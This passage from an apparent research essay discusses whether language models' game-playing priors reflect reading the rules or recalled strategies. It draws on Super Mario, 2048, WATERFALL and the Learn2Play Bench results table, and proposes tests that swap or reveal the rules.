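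These checks look for memorised content, such as images and dialogue, but an action prior could come from a memorised strategy. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the score is the distance Mario travels through the level, and "keep running right" is famous advice. This advice suits a state-free prior, and a model can know it without knowing the order of the scenery. The researchers also deliberately left out general knowledge of the game, such as that question-mark blocks may contain mushrooms.

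*Tetris*, *2048*, *Candy Crush* and *Sokoban* were not checked, on the grounds that they have too many possible positions for much overlap with the training data. A model is therefore unlikely to have memorised a move for each position, but a single strategy can cover millions of positions. In *2048*, where players slide numbered tiles around a grid, the usual advice is to keep the largest tile in a corner by pressing mainly two of the four directions, a preference that even a state-free prior can express.

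### New games with familiar words

Writing a new game avoids most of these problems because no guide to it exists. But its designers still have to describe it with existing words, and the model already associates general knowledge with those words.

Triantafyllidis, Christianos and colleagues (2026), in *WATERFALL*, had a model write reward functions for agents in four simulated tasks. They randomised the layouts and changed the tasks from their original versions, partly so that the model would rely less on memory. Their main experiments don't compare the altered tasks with the originals, so it is unknown how much the changes reduced that reliance.

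Randomising a task can leave the meaning of its objects intact. In one task from Triantafyllidis and colleagues, a locked door, a fire and an enemy block the way to the goal in random order, and the agent has to find a key, a bucket and a sword. Although nobody could memorise the order of the obstacles, anyone who recognises the objects knows which tool goes with which obstacle, even without a stated rule. The researchers acknowledge that they have minimised this kind of meaning but not eliminated it.

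Everyday knowledge of this sort differs from recall of a particular game, and it may even be what makes an action prior useful in new tasks. The researcher still has to separate it from reading the rules, because a model might give "use bucket on fire" a high probability whatever the description says. One possible test is to write a version in which the bucket opens the door and the key puts out the fire, and describe it accurately. A model that reads the description would then change its suggestions.

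### Games with hidden rules

Several recent benchmarks use new games but don't tell the player the rules. They test whether a model can learn from experience, which is a different ability from reading a description.

The most relevant study is *Learn2Play Bench* (October 2026), for which Li, Qiu and colleagues wrote 20 text games with unfamiliar or counterintuitive rules. In one, the player gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch, while working hard doesn't help. The player receives a goal and a list of actions and has to discover everything else from the results. Each model played a game for five episodes, or ten in the five hardest games, and repeated the whole process three times with no memory of the earlier attempts.

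The table gives some results on the benchmark's normalised scale. "Best" is a player's highest score in a series of episodes, and "improvement" is the average score over the last few episodes minus the average over the first few. The models played through OpenCode, a program that lets them keep notes and run calculations, unless the table names another program.

| Player | Best | Average | Improvement |
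|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 53.8 | 21.3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 |
| Top human in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Top five humans in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 |

Claude Opus 5.5 outscored the average of the five best people in each game, so current models are strong at these games compared with most of the students who took part. Li and colleagues emphasise that the top humans outscored every model, but this compares the best of 21 to 30 people, chosen separately for each game, with each model's average over its attempts.

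In a separate comparison using a simpler setup without OpenCode, Claude Opus 5 averaged 36.6 when it kept nothing from one episode to the next, and its scores fell by 5.1 points over the series. With the full record of earlier episodes in its prompt, it averaged 48.2 and its scores rose by 11.4 points. The improvement therefore came from learning from earlier episodes. The 36.6 average reflects what the model could do with general knowledge and the feedback within a single episode.

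In half of the games, the characters, objects or layout change between episodes while the rules stay the same. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per episode when everything stayed the same, but by only 2.2 when the details changed. Claude Opus 5 improved by 4.1 and 3.5, respectively. Some agents kept choosing the same menu position after the menu's contents had changed. This is the same mistake as pressing the old button in *Freeway* after a swap, except that the agent remembers the position from its own play rather than its training data.

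*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) also hides the goal. Players explore 43 small grid worlds without rewards. They must then predict hidden parts of the screen, notice when a rule changes, or plan a route to a given arrangement. The 517 human participants did substantially better than five leading models of the time. ARC-AGI-3, a 2026 benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, also puts players in unfamiliar visual environments. Li and colleagues point out that its scores depend partly on how well a model interprets images.

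A good score on any of these benchmarks is little evidence that a model reads the task, because the prompt contains no rules to read. The score is still relevant to LLM-Explorer, whose prompts include past actions and rewards that a model could learn from in the same way.

Games like these could still be used to test reading if the researcher revealed the rules. In the promotion game, one prompt would state that stealing lunch leads to promotion and another would leave this out. The researcher would ask for an action distribution before any play, so that feedback couldn't affect it. If the model gave "steal lunch" a probability of 0.05 without the rule and 0.70 with it, the increase would almost certainly come from reading the rule, since the game is new and common sense favours hard work.

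Writing new games would be safer than reusing the published ones, because Li and colleagues explain in an appendix what players have to learn in each.
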